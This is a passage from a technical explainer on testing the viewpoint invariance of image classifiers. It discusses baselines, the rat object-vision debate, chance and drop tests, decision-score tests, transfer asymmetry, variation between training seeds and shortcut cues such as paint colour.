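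Their filter baseline is easy to reuse. It converts each image to grayscale and passes it through 96 filters, one for each combination of 16 edge orientations and six scales. It then clips the responses to the range 0 to 1, rescales each one relative to its neighbours, and trains a linear classifier on a compressed version of the result. A pixel baseline skips the filters and trains the linear classifier on the pixel values. In a cross-viewpoint test, both baselines should train on the same trained-view images as the main classifier and be tested on the same held-out view.

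Both the pixel and edge baselines are worth running. On Caltech101, a pixel classifier scored 17% with 30 training images per category, about 50 points below the edge model. In *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human*, which used five categories on plain backgrounds, both kinds of model matched people when the objects did not vary. The pixel model's accuracy collapsed at the first step of variation, while the edge model's held up for one step and then fell sharply.

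Even the better of the two scores may be too low a baseline. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms* treats the edge model's score as a lower bound on the trivial regularity in a test set, since some other simple method might do better. In the bus example, the grayscale recipe would miss red paint, but a pixel classifier given color images might find it. If a color pixel classifier does surprisingly well on a new view, the tester should look for a simple cue that is stable across views.

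### Did the rats' test need invariant recognition?

A dispute about rats shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a result. Zoccolan, Oertelt and colleagues (2009), in *A rodent model for the study of invariant visual object recognition*, trained six rats to tell apart two computer-rendered, three-lobed objects by licking one of two tubes to report which was on the screen. The objects could appear at six sizes and nine angles, up to 60° to either side, giving a grid of 54 conditions. Training covered 14 of them, one full row and one full column. The test added the other 40, which were new combinations of sizes and angles the rats had already seen.

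The rats got about 70% right on the new combinations, and were above chance the first time they saw them. Zoccolan and colleagues argued that simple image matching could not explain this. On average, the pixels in two images of the same object differed almost twice as much as the pixels in images of the two different objects at the same size and angle. Simulated V1 cells gave a similar result.

But average differences don't determine what a trained classifier can do. Suppose images of two objects have 100 pixels each, of which 90 change in the same way when either object turns, and the other 10 always differ between the objects. Two views of one object then differ in 90 pixels, while matched views of the two objects differ in only 10. Yet a classifier that uses only those 10 pixels can classify every view correctly.

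Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, trained a linear classifier on the pixels of the 14 training images of each object. It scored 93% on those images and 89% on the 40 new conditions, well above the rats' scores. The images could therefore be sorted without invariant recognition, so the rats' success was not evidence that the rats had it.

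The pixel model in the chick experiments did much worse, but it compared test images with only one remembered object. Rats had feedback on both objects, so the fair comparison for them is a classifier trained on labelled examples of both. In general, a baseline should get the same training as the learner it is compared with.

Vinken and Op de Beeck also used readouts from successive layers of a network as a graded series of baselines. They took AlexNet and VGG-16, two older convolutional networks already trained to classify photographs, and recorded each layer's activity for the training images. For each layer, they standardised and compressed these features, using only the training images to set the scaling, then trained a linear classifier and tested it on the new conditions. The earliest layer whose classifier matches the learner's score gives a rough idea of how much processing the test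 requires. For the two rat objects, the classifier trained on the first layer was already nearly perfect.

Another rat experiment, which used videos, was much harder than the one with two objects. The rats learned to choose five-second videos of a rat over videos of other moving objects, and then saw new videos. On these, a pixel classifier scored 66% and readouts from AlexNet's first layers were at chance. AlexNet did not exceed the rats until the fourth of its five convolutional layers. When Vinken and Op de Beeck repeated the tests with random weights in AlexNet, the untrained network did well on the two objects but stayed below the rats on the videos at every layer. Only the video test therefore required learned features. Because the pixel classifier beat the first layers on the videos, a separate pixel baseline is still needed alongside layer readouts.

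### What the rats saw

Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025), in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, replied that the baselines had an easier task than the rats. Rats have blurry vision, and these rats could move their heads, so the image reaching the eye changed from trial to trial even when the image on the screen stayed the same.

To imitate the blur, the researchers simulated an observer that had to distinguish striped patterns from plain gray. They adjusted the blur and noise in its images until its sensitivity to stripes of different widths matched measurements from rats. For head movement, they used earlier tracking data, in which head angle varied over about 60° up and down, 20° from side to side and 35° in tilt. They converted these angles into shifts and rotations of the image and fed thousands of randomly altered copies to VGG-16.

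With these images, readouts from the first four layers were close to chance. Accuracy passed the rats' 70% between layers 6 and 8 and levelled off near 90% in the deepest layers. When Muratore and colleagues removed the alterations, the first layer was more accurate than the rats, as Vinken and Op de Beeck had found.

They also argued that overall accuracy is a poor basis for comparison, because rats make errors even on easy trials, and preferred to compare how accuracy varies across the 54 conditions. The correlation between the rats' pattern and the network's was about 0.8 at layers 7 to 10, but without the alterations it was low at every layer. Vinken and Op de Beeck had found something similar by a different method. Features from the first layer explained about 35–50% of the variation in the rats' accuracy across new conditions, while those from later convolutional layers explained over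 80%. The two groups therefore agree that the rats' pattern of errors is more like that of a network's middle layers than its first layer.

Muratore and colleagues then used harder tasks. In one, masks with randomly placed holes hid parts of the objects. The rats lost little accuracy, but readouts from most layers of VGG-16 lost a lot, and only the final layers came close to the rats. In another, rats that had learned to pick out a solid three-lobed object saw altered versions of it, each shown both as a solid and as an outline. The rats classified the solid and the outline the same way about 70% of the time, and again only the last layers of VGG-16 matched them. These results are good evidence that rat vision can do more than the original test required, but they concern hidden parts and missing surfaces more than changes of viewpoint.

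Vinken and Op de Beeck showed that a pixel classifier can pass the 2009 test on the images as displayed, and that the original argument from average pixel differences does not rule out a simple strategy. Muratore and colleagues showed that this conclusion depends on giving the baseline clean, centred images. Their claim that the rats faced a much harder task is plausible, but it depends on how well they simulated the rats' view. They converted head rotation directly into image movement and did not allow for eye movements that might compensate. At the viewing distance of 30 cm, their formula gives vertical shifts of up to 17 cm in either direction, on a screen 27 cm high. Vinken and Op de Beeck had varied the objects' positions and found no qualitative difference, so it would help to know which of Muratore and colleagues' alterations matters most.

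There is also no pixel baseline for the 40 new conditions under these altered images. Muratore and colleagues trained a pixel classifier, but on different images and with examples of every view. It beat the earliest layers, so those layers' near-chance scores on the 2009 task don't guarantee that pixels would fail too. An untrained VGG-16 also reached a correlation of 0.8 with the rats' pattern, though only in its deepest convolutional layers. The 2009 task may therefore require repeated filtering and pooling but not features learned from photographs.

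None of this identifies the features that the rats used. *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (Schnell, Leemans and colleagues, 2023) came closer by using a network to choose the test images. Rats scored 65% on pairs of new images where the network's early layers did better than its late ones, and 56% on pairs where the early layers did worse. People showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that rats rely more on simple features than people do. A tester can apply the same approach to an AI classifier by running the simple baselines before the main test and choosing held-out images on which they fail.

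### Giving the baseline the same task

The tester of an AI classifier usually knows exactly what the input is, so there is less room for this kind of dispute. The baseline should receive images with the same resolution, cropping and random shifts as the main classifier. If the main classifier will receive blurred or badly framed images in use, the test should include such images for both it and the baseline.

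Differences in error rate between a baseline and a classifier can also distort the comparison. In *The importance of contrast features in rat vision*, Schnell, Vinken and Op de Beeck (2023) trained readouts to tell faces from other images, a task rats had also learned. The readouts made no errors on the training images, but the rats made many. When the researchers added noise until the readouts' training scores matched the rats', the results changed substantially, and the best layer reached only about 65% on new images. If a baseline and a classifier differ in same-view accuracy, the tester should report that difference alongside their cross-view scores.

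The best simple baseline depends on the target. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) trained linear readouts on eight pretrained vision models to estimate the direction from which a camera views two spheres. As a baseline, Ding gave a small network only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows. It was as accurate as the models on the trained camera paths, and stayed accurate on new paths within the range of the training cameras. Outside that range, its average error rose to 63°, compared with 90° for guessing. Seven of the eight models had average errors of 6–8° there, and the other reached 22°. Although the target was viewing direction, a similar problem could arise with object categories. If a held-out view lies between trained views, a few simple measurements may do as well as a good classifier.

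### Training on the test view

To find the ceiling in the bus example, the tester trains the same kind of classifier on side views of buses and trucks and tests it on the side views used in the main test. The two sets should contain different vehicles, as in the main test, and the number of training images should match the main experiment. If there are too few vehicles to set some aside, the tester can divide them into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been tested. The tester should then score the main classifier on the same vehicles.

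*WILDS* calls this design test-to-test and distinguishes it from a mixed-to-test design, which trains on both conditions and tests on the new one. For the buses, the tester would replace some of the front views in the training set with side views and keep the total the same. This needs fewer side views, which are often scarce, but it may give a lower ceiling because the classifier has to handle both views. *WOODS* (2022), a similar benchmark for data recorded over time, favours the mixed design on the ground that a model trained only on the test condition can set a standard unattainable in practice. The mixed ceiling seems better when the classifier is meant to work from both views, and the test-to-test ceiling seems better for measuring how much information the side view contains.

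The training settings can also affect the ceiling. *WILDS* reused settings chosen for performance under changed conditions, so its ceilings are slightly lower than they could have been. When the main test uses a linear readout, the tester can leave the network unchanged and train only a new readout on the test view. This gives the ceiling for the network's existing features, and retraining the whole network might raise it. A low ceiling after full retraining may mean that the view carries too little information to identify the category.

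### The share of performance recovered

With a floor and a ceiling, the tester can express the cross-view score as a share of the available range:

share recovered = (cross-view accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the classifier did no better than the floor, and a share of 1 means it matched the ceiling, which is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the test view. Suppose that in a test with five categories, cross-view accuracy is 62%, a pixel classifier scores 45%, the ceiling is 88% and chance is 20%.

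| Floor | Calculation | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, 20% | (62 − 20) / (88 − 20) = 42 / 68 | About 62% |
| Pixel classifier, 45% | (62 − 45) / (88 − 45) = 17 / 43 | About 40% |

The classifier recovers well over half of the range above chance, but a method that doesn't model how objects rotate can achieve much of that. If an edge model scored 55% and we used that score as the floor instead of chance, the share recovered would fall to 7/33, or about 21%. Raising the floor lowers the share whenever the classifier scores below the ceiling, so the share means little unless the tester reports which floor was used.

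On the MoCA cooking videos, a convolutional classifier trained on the side view scored 64.8% on the front view. With chance at about 5% and the same-view accuracies of 91–96% as approximate ceilings, the classifier kept roughly 66–70% of the above-chance accuracy. Replacing chance with a pixel or edge baseline that scored above 5% would lower that share.

The formula is unreliable when the floor is close to the ceiling. If they are 5 points apart, an error of 2 points in cross-view accuracy changes the share by 40 points. The formula also gives a negative share when the floor is above the score being tested, as with the rats' 70% against the pixel classifier's 89%. That would mean only that this test left the rats almost no room to do better than the pixel classifier, not that they are worse at recognising objects in general. The tester should therefore report the cross-view score, the floors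 and the ceiling for each held-out view along with the share, and test whether the score is significantly above the floor.

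## What a high score and a drop each allow one to conclude

If the bus classifier's 60% on side views is significantly above the 50% it would get by guessing, something it learned from front views also helps with side views, though this could be a small part of what it learned. If the 60% is also significantly below its 95% on front views, its responses change with the view, though they may still have a lot in common across the two views. Neither result shows how much the classifier depends on the view.

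In *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023) treat these comparisons as tests against two extremes, complete invariance and complete dependence. Under complete dependence, which they call specificity, the responses to an object from two views have nothing in common. Most real systems probably lie in between. A tolerant system is closer to invariance, and a sensitive one is closer to dependence.

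The chance test compares cross-view accuracy with chance. A score above chance can rule out complete dependence on viewpoint, but both sensitive and tolerant systems can do this well. The drop test compares cross-view accuracy with same-view accuracy. A drop can rule out complete invariance, but even a tolerant system can show one.

Researchers have often concluded more than this from the chance test. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, review brain studies that train a classifier in one condition and test it in another. In their example, people see or touch apples and bananas. If a classifier trained on brain activity from seeing the fruit also works on activity from touching it, they write, "then we conclude that the representation is modality invariant". Strictly, the result shows only that the two kinds of activity have something in common.

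### Running both tests

Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend running both tests and reading the results together:

| | Cross-view accuracy not significantly above chance | Cross-view accuracy significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| No significant drop from same-view accuracy | Inconclusive | Tolerance or invariance likely |
| Significant drop from same-view accuracy | Sensitivity or complete dependence likely | Inconclusive |

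Soto and Narasiwodeyar justify the conclusion "tolerance or invariance likely" by noting that both tests use the same data with the same noise. If the data were good enough to reveal above-chance accuracy but revealed no drop, the system is probably closer to invariance. This assumes that the two tests are about equally powerful, but in one of their own simulations the tests differed in power. As noise increased, the drop test lost power sooner than the chance test, and the two tests together often indicated tolerance in a simulated code that had none.

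The verdict also depends on how many images the tester has. Suppose the bus classifier gets 380 of 400 new front views right (95%) and 240 of 400 side views (60%), with a different vehicle in every photograph. If the classifier were guessing, the standard error of its score on 400 images would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 2.5 points, so 60% is 4 standard errors above chance. Accuracy over all 800 images is 77.5%, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.775 × 0.225 × 2 / 400) = 3.0 points, and the 35-point drop is about 12 standard errors. The side-view score and the drop both exceed the usual cutoff of about 2 standard errors, so the joint verdict is inconclusive.

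Here is the same calculation for other sample sizes, and for a better classifier that scores 92% on side views:

| Front | Side | Images per view | Standard errors above chance | Standard errors of drop | Joint verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 40 | 1.3 | 3.7 | Sensitivity or complete dependence likely |
| 95% | 60% | 400 | 4.0 | 11.9 | Inconclusive |
| 95% | 92% | 400 | 16.8 | 1.7 | Tolerance or invariance likely |
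| 95% | 92% | 2,000 | 37.6 | 3.8 | Inconclusive |

For both classifiers, the tester with less data reaches the more definite conclusion. Very few classifiers lie exactly at either extreme, so with enough images both tests will be significant. This matters more in AI, where a tester can often add thousands of images, than in brain imaging, where data are noisy and expensive.

With a large test set, estimating the size of the drop is more useful. For the better classifier with 2,000 images per view, the drop is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 4.5. If the tester decided beforehand to accept any drop below 5 points, this classifier passes, even though it isn't invariant. For the weaker classifier with 400 images per view, the interval is about 30 to 40 points. The share of performance recovered, described above, then expresses the cross-view score in relative terms.

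Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle from radar images taken at downward angles of 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°. Chance accuracy was 2.5%. Networks trained at one angle scored 83–89% on new images from that angle and 22–72% on images from the others. Each angle has about 7,000 test images, so for every pair of angles both tests would be significant and the joint verdict would be inconclusive.

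The sizes of the drops are much more informative. Average accuracy was 58% when the test angle was 15° from the training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The drops may be somewhat overstated, though. Shaya measured same-view accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training images. Images of the same vehicle from neighbouring horizontal angles are nearly identical, so some held-out images may have had close copies in training.

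### A false finding of invariance in the visual cortex

Even the modest conclusion from the chance test can be wrong when the measurements are indirect. Soto and Narasiwodeyar showed this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain called voxels, each containing very many neurons. They studied the primary visual cortex because its code is well understood. Most neurons there respond to edges of a particular orientation in a particular place, so a different set of neurons signals the same position when the orientation changes.

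Five people viewed striped patterns, each shown in one of four positions and at one of four orientations. Each person completed about 3,240 trials in eight hours of scanning, while doing an unrelated task at the centre of the screen. The researchers trained a linear readout to distinguish two of the positions using patterns of one orientation, then tested it on all four orientations. Orientation corresponds to viewpoint in a cross-viewpoint test. Repeating the analysis for each training orientation and each person gave 20 analyses.

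The readouts were highly accurate on both the trained orientation and the new ones, and the chance test was significant every time. The usual interpretation would be that the visual cortex encodes position independently of orientation, which is known to be false. The drop test found no significant drop in anyone's data, so using the joint table with accuracy alone would have led to the wrong conclusion, "tolerance or invariance likely". A more sensitive test, which uses the readout's decision scores, detected a failure of invariance in 17 of the 20 analyses and in all five people.

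The size of the voxels explains this. The position that neurons respond to changes gradually across the visual cortex, on about the same scale as a voxel, while neurons that prefer different orientations are mixed together much more finely. When the stripes turn, different neurons within a voxel become active, but the voxel's total activity stays about the same.

"False" needs qualification here. Soto and Narasiwodeyar acknowledge that a minority of neurons in this area respond regardless of orientation, so the code is sensitive to orientation but not completely dependent on it. The readouts could also tell the position of a pattern from a scan at any of the four orientations. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the neurons themselves encode position independently of orientation. The same problem arises when a tester uses a readout to make claims about how an AI network represents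 objects internally, but not when the tester only measures how often a classifier gives the right answer on side views.

### Comparing decision scores

Accuracy depends only on the labels a readout gives, and discards most of the information in the scores behind them. The decision-score test, which Soto and Narasiwodeyar call the decoding separability test, uses all of it. Applied to the buses, it works as follows:

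1. Train the readout on front views. Its decision score z for an image is the weighted sum minus the threshold, so a positive score means "bus" and a negative one means "truck".
2. Compute the scores of new images and sort them into four sets: buses from the front, buses from the side, trucks from the front and trucks from the side.
3. Smooth each set into a curve p(z) that shows how common each score is.
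4. For each category, measure the area between the front-view curve and the side-view curve. It is 0 if the curves are identical and 2 if they do not overlap at all.
5. Add up the areas for the categories:

D = Σ ∫ |p_front(z) − p_side(z)| dz

6. Shuffle the view labels among the images at random and recalculate D. Repeat this many times (Soto and Narasiwodeyar used 5,000). If very few of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, the scores change with the view.

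Suppose buses score about +3 from the front and +1 from the side, trucks score about −3 and −1, and no image is more than 0.5 away from its average. The classifier gets every image right from both views, so accuracy doesn't change. But the front and side curves don't overlap, so D reaches its maximum of 4. The shift would matter if the classifier's owner acted only on scores above +2, because they would miss every bus seen from the side.

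The same thing can happen in working AI systems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) compares two networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and differ only in the random seed for the last stage of training. On the four camera types in the training data, a given score meant nearly the same probability of disease for both networks. On a fifth type, absent from training, the probabilities differed markedly.

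The decision-score test isn't always more sensitive than the drop test. Soto and Narasiwodeyar also trained readouts to identify the orientation of stripes in one position and tested them in the others. Accuracy was well below its ceiling. The drop test detected a failure of invariance in all eight analyses where the readout beat chance in the trained position. The decision-score test detected one in eight of the ten analyses overall. Soto and Narasiwodeyar suggest that the shuffling procedure may have had less statistical power, and they recommend the decision-score test mainly for large datasets because it has to estimate whole curves. It seems sensible to run both tests and rely more on decision scores when accuracy is close to 100%.

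Two changes would help when the test is used on an AI classifier. If the test set has several photographs of each vehicle, the tester should keep each vehicle's photographs together when shuffling, because photographs of the same vehicle tend to get similar scores. The tester should also report D itself, since with thousands of images even a trivial shift in scores will be statistically significant.

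### Generalisation created by mixing signals

The visual cortex result is an example of a broader problem with indirect measurements: they can mix signals and so produce false evidence of invariance. Suppose one neuron responds to buses from the front and another responds to buses from the side. A sensor that records the sum of the two gives the same reading for both views, so a readout trained on the sensor will generalise across views even though neither neuron does. Mixing cannot produce false evidence against invariance, because if each neuron responds identically to both views, their sum is identical too.

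Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, simulated how often spurious generalisation between contexts would mislead researchers. They created 100 neurons and two contexts. In each context, a different set of neurons distinguished two categories, and no neuron was informative in both, so any generalisation between them would be spurious. They then mixed the 100 signals into 10 measurements, repeated this for 20 simulated participants, and ran the experiment 1,000 times.

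When the patterns were random and differed between participants, 5% of experiments showed significant generalisation, which is the error rate the test allows. The rate rose when participants shared a pattern or when most neurons responded more strongly to the same category, and in extreme cases it was close to 100%. Testing more participants does not solve this, because the error is in the same direction in all of them.

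Sandhaeger and Siegel also simulated MEG recordings, using real head scans from 19 people. They found that two unrelated neural codes 50 mm apart in the brain, with signals of realistic strength, would produce significant generalisation in about 70% of experiments. The cross-view result in the MEG study of human actions therefore shows that the sensor signals shared a pattern across views, but it doesn't establish that the same neurons responded to an action seen from either side.

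It is less clear how common the problem is in practice. Soto and Narasiwodeyar calculated how many ways of combining neural signals would make a completely dependent code look exactly invariant. With ten types of neuron in each of two contexts and four stimuli, the combination has 20 weights and must satisfy four equations, which leaves 16 of the 20 dimensions free. They conclude that most possible measurements would give false invariance. This does not follow, because weights chosen at random would almost never satisfy the four equations exactly, just as a point chosen at random in a three-dimensional room would almost never lie exactly on a two-dimensional tabletop.

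Their next simulation is better evidence because they did not choose the weights to create the problem. It had two separate populations of neurons that encoded the stimulus in similar ways. The chance test gave false positives almost 100% of the time when the voxels mixed the two populations similarly, and still about 30% of the time when the mixing differed greatly.

Sandhaeger and Siegel suggest comparing the observed generalisation with what two identical codes would produce. They measure the distance between categories, allowing for noise, instead of accuracy. If the distance is 4 in one context and 1 in the other, identical codes should give about √(4 × 1) = 2 across contexts. An observed value of 0.5 would be only a quarter of that and could easily come from mixing. In their MEG simulations, spurious generalisation reached about 70% of the expected value only when both codes were in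 the same brain area and the signals were strong.

Mixing is much less of a problem with AI models, because the tester can usually record every unit in a layer directly. Mixing can still occur if the tester uses pooled features, such as averages over all positions in an image. Different units might respond to the front and the side of a bus, and averaging could hide this. But if the network's own final layer also uses those averages, the generalisation is a real property of the classifier, and would be misleading only as evidence about the layers before the pooling.

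Direct access also makes it more reasonable to measure how invariant a system is, instead of testing only the two extremes. In a third simulation, Soto and Narasiwodeyar measured how much the responses to a stimulus in two contexts overlapped. The overlap calculated from the neurons correlated fairly well with the change they had built into the code (−0.77). The best estimate from simulated voxels explained only 14% of the variation in the neuron-level measure.

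### Transfer in each direction

Other difficulties apply fully to AI models. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, which hides differences between easy views, and transfer from view A to view B can differ from transfer from B to A. In one brain study that Kaplan and colleagues review, a classifier trained on imagined hand movements worked on real ones, but a classifier trained on real movements failed on imagined ones. This asymmetry may not have a psychological explanation.

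van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, showed that noise is enough to cause this. They simulated two datasets with exactly the same underlying pattern and added more noise to one of them. Classifiers did better when they trained on the noisy dataset and were tested on the clean one than the other way round. With a large difference in noise, the gap was over 10 percentage points. When the noise was equal, it disappeared.

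This happens because the noisy dataset is a harder test, even though clean data should make better training data. In noisy data the categories overlap, so even a good boundary makes many errors. In clean data they are far enough apart that a boundary that is slightly off still separates them.

Asymmetry also appeared when the two datasets were equally noisy but the informative features of one were a subset of the other's. Something similar could happen with buses if the passenger windows are visible from both the front and the side but the grille is visible only from the front. A classifier trained on side views would have to learn the windows, which it could also use on front views. One trained on front views may learn the grille, which would not help it on side views.

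In *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a fixed network's features separated healthy from pneumonia images in each of five chest X-ray collections. They then trained models on each collection, adapted them to unlabelled images from another, and tested them there. In all ten pairs, transfer was better from the less separable collection to the more separable one than in the reverse direction. The pairs are not independent, since they come from only five collections, but the direction is what would be expected from the noise simulation.

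Separability only partly explains Shaya's radar results. Networks trained at 60° had the lowest same-view accuracy, and transfer from 60° was better than transfer to it in all three pairs. For example, accuracy was 49.8% from 60° to 45° and 41.6% from 45° to 60°. But transfer between 15° and 45° was also uneven, at 41.0% from 15° to 45° and 47.4% in reverse, even though networks trained at those two angles had nearly equal same-view accuracy.

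The gaps can be large enough to change a practical decision. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) compares systems for spotting unusual events in surveillance video, using a score (AUC) on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across pairs of datasets, the scores in the two directions differed by 0.113 on average and by up to 0.205.

Comparing drops can also give a different ranking of the two training directions than comparing cross-view scores. In *Hierarchical and Multimodal Data for Daily Activity Understanding* (2025), a network trained on one home camera scored 89% on that camera's view and 15% on the other's. When trained on the second camera, it scored 72% on that camera's view and 5% on the first's. Training on the first camera gave the larger drop (74 points against 67) but also the higher cross-view score.

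Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck advise reporting both directions and basing the conclusion on the better one. This is reasonable for testing whether two brain patterns have anything in common, provided the analysis accounts for having two chances to succeed. It is a poor rule for an AI system that will be used in only one direction. If a company trains a classifier on front views of vehicles and its cameras will see them from the side, good transfer from side to front doesn't show that the classifier will work.

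### Repeating the training

These conclusions apply only to the classifier tested. A second classifier trained with the same code and images but a different random seed may score the same on the trained view and differently on the held-out one. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification. Several solutions work equally well on images like those in the training set, and chance determines which one training reaches.

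In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. The effect was smaller on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and arrangements and so is closer to a change of viewpoint than pixelation is. The standard deviation there was only 0.2 points, about twice that on ordinary photographs of the same categories.

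Later studies have found similar variation in other settings. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues varied training settings such as the learning rate (*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, 2026). They found that classifiers with nearly identical accuracy on familiar categories could differ markedly in how well a readout of their features classified new categories. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports five training runs of a standard network for a robot pushing task. The error in the object's final angle was 9.6° larger on average for orientations absent from training, with a standard deviation of 4.0° between runs.

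Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation, because graphics processors can carry out parallel operations in a different order each time, as *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) points out. In that study, 80 runs of ResNet-50 on the same small training set averaged 58% on a test of generalisation, with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

The variation is sometimes smaller. Across Shaya's three runs for each set of training angles, the standard deviation on held-out angles averaged 0.7 points and never exceeded 1.5. These networks all started from the same pretrained weights, which may have made the runs more alike. The tester therefore has to measure the variation in each case.

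Suppose five separately trained copies of the bus classifier all score about 95% on front views, but score 52%, 58%, 60%, 63% and 67% on the same 400 side views. A score of 52% is not significantly above chance, so a tester who had trained only that copy would conclude that sensitivity or complete dependence was likely. A tester with any of the other four would get an inconclusive result. The average is 60% with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about 53% to 67%. The interval for a single copy scoring 60% on 400 images is narrower, 55% to 65%, but it describes only that copy.

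A claim about a training method or an architecture, including a claim that one method beats another, needs several training runs, and the tester should report the spread between them as well as the average. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one method is better. A company that will use one trained classifier has to test that classifier, because a good average over other runs doesn't guarantee that it will do well on side views.

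## Passing the test with a cue that survives the change of view

Repeated training runs show how much a cross-view score depends on chance, but they can't reveal a shortcut that every copy of the classifier has learned and that works from both viewpoints. If nearly all the red vehicles in the training set are buses, all five copies of the bus classifier may learn to rely on red paint and still do well on side views. A simple model of the classifier's score shows why this shortcut doesn't lower their test results.

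### What the drop depends on

Suppose the classifier uses three cues. The first, c, is evidence about the target concept, such as passenger windows. The second, s, is a view-stable cue, such as red paint. The third, b, is a view-bound cue, such as the badge on the grille. Each has the value +1 when it points to a bus and −1 when it points to a truck. The classifier multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results, and answers "bus" if the total is positive:

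z = w_c·c + w_s·s + w_b·b

Let y be +1 for a real bus and −1 for a real truck, so that yz is positive whenever the answer is right. A cue that agrees with the label with probability p adds its weight times p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, to the average of yz. Assume for now that the windows and the paint are equally reliable from both views and only the badge becomes less reliable. The windows and paint then add the same amount to both averages, and cancel when we subtract one from the other:

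average yz (front) − average yz (side) = 2w_b × [p_b(front) − p_b(side)]

The only weight left is w_b. If it is zero and the cues' errors are independent, accuracy is also the same from both views, however the classifier divides its weight between windows and paint. The drop test can therefore penalise only reliance on the badge, and it doesn't always do that. For example, with weights of 5 for the windows and 1 each for the paint and badge, the badge never changes an answer, so accuracy doesn't fall. The decision-score test could still detect the change.

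Unlike the drop in accuracy, cross-view accuracy depends on the other two weights. But it is higher when the model gives more weight to whichever cue is more reliable from the side, which may be the paint.

*From Training to Deployment* (2026) uses the same asymmetry to look for spurious features in a trained model by measuring how much the model's sensitivity to each feature varies between environments. In a linear causal model, the method identifies the spurious features exactly, but only if they shift between environments and the causal features do not. A tester can make a similar check before training by counting how often each cue they can name agrees with the label in each view. If red paint agrees with the label equally often from the front and the side, the test cannot show whether the model relies on paint.

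### When the shortcut scores higher than the concept

Suppose that, from either view, the windows indicate the correct vehicle 90% of the time and the paint 95% of the time. The badge indicates the correct vehicle 98% of the time from the front and 50% of the time from the side. The cues' errors are independent.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear model with one feature for the concept and any number of shortcuts, and we can use its weights to combine the cues. If each cue is coded as +1 or −1, logistic regression with unlimited data gives a cue of reliability p the weight log(p / (1 − p)). The weights here are 2.20 for the windows, 2.94 for the paint and 3.89 for the badge. Any two of them add up to more than the third, so a classifier that uses all three cues predicts the class that most of them indicate.

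| Cues used | Front views | Side views | Front views where the paint misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Paint | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Badge | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| All three | 99.2% | 92.5% | 88% |
| Windows and paint | 95% | 95% | 0% |

The test exposes the badge classifier, but the paint classifier scores higher than the one that uses the windows, and neither of those two shows any drop. The baselines described earlier don't fix this ranking, because a classifier trained on side views can also use the paint. If that classifier uses both windows and paint, its 95% accuracy is the ceiling. With chance as the floor, the paint classifier recovers the full range between them, and the windows classifier recovers 40 of the 45 percentage points, or 89%.

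The last row shows that a classifier can give the concept substantial weight without the concept affecting any answer. The paint has more weight than the windows, so whenever the two disagree, the classifier gives the answer that the paint indicates. Its accuracy is therefore the same as that of a classifier that ignores the windows.

Removing a view-bound cue can make a model rely more on a view-stable one. Suppose the tester sees the drop from 99.2% to 92.5%, masks the badge in every image and retrains. Side-view accuracy rises to 95% and the drop disappears. But on front views of vehicles with misleading paint, accuracy falls from 88% to zero, because it took the badge and the windows together to outweigh the paint. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) documented this effect in trained networks, where methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. Alavi proves when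 it happens in the linear model, where removing one shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of images but can lower it on other groups.

A more reliable concept detector would not necessarily solve the problem. Even when every cue is always right in training, gradient descent on Alavi's model gives weight to the shortcuts. Each cue's contribution to the score is proportional to the square of its size in the input. If the paint signal is twice as strong as the window signal, it contributes four times as much, and the paint will determine the classification when the two cues conflict.

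*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how a classifier can learn a shortcut instead of the concept. Once the classifier fits most of its training images with the shortcut, those images produce little further error, so further training does little to make it learn the concept.

More data of the same kind won't reveal which cue is the shortcut. Alavi points out that two causal accounts can fit the same training data but differ on which feature is stable. For example, the buses in a set of photographs might all be red because the city requires it or because the photographer visited only one depot.

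### Cues that are visible from every side

Many documented shortcuts would probably still work after a change of viewpoint, but most of the evidence comes from datasets that do not vary viewpoint in a controlled way. Li and colleagues report results for standard classifiers on several of these datasets, including two in which a visible feature of the scene or the person predicts the label.

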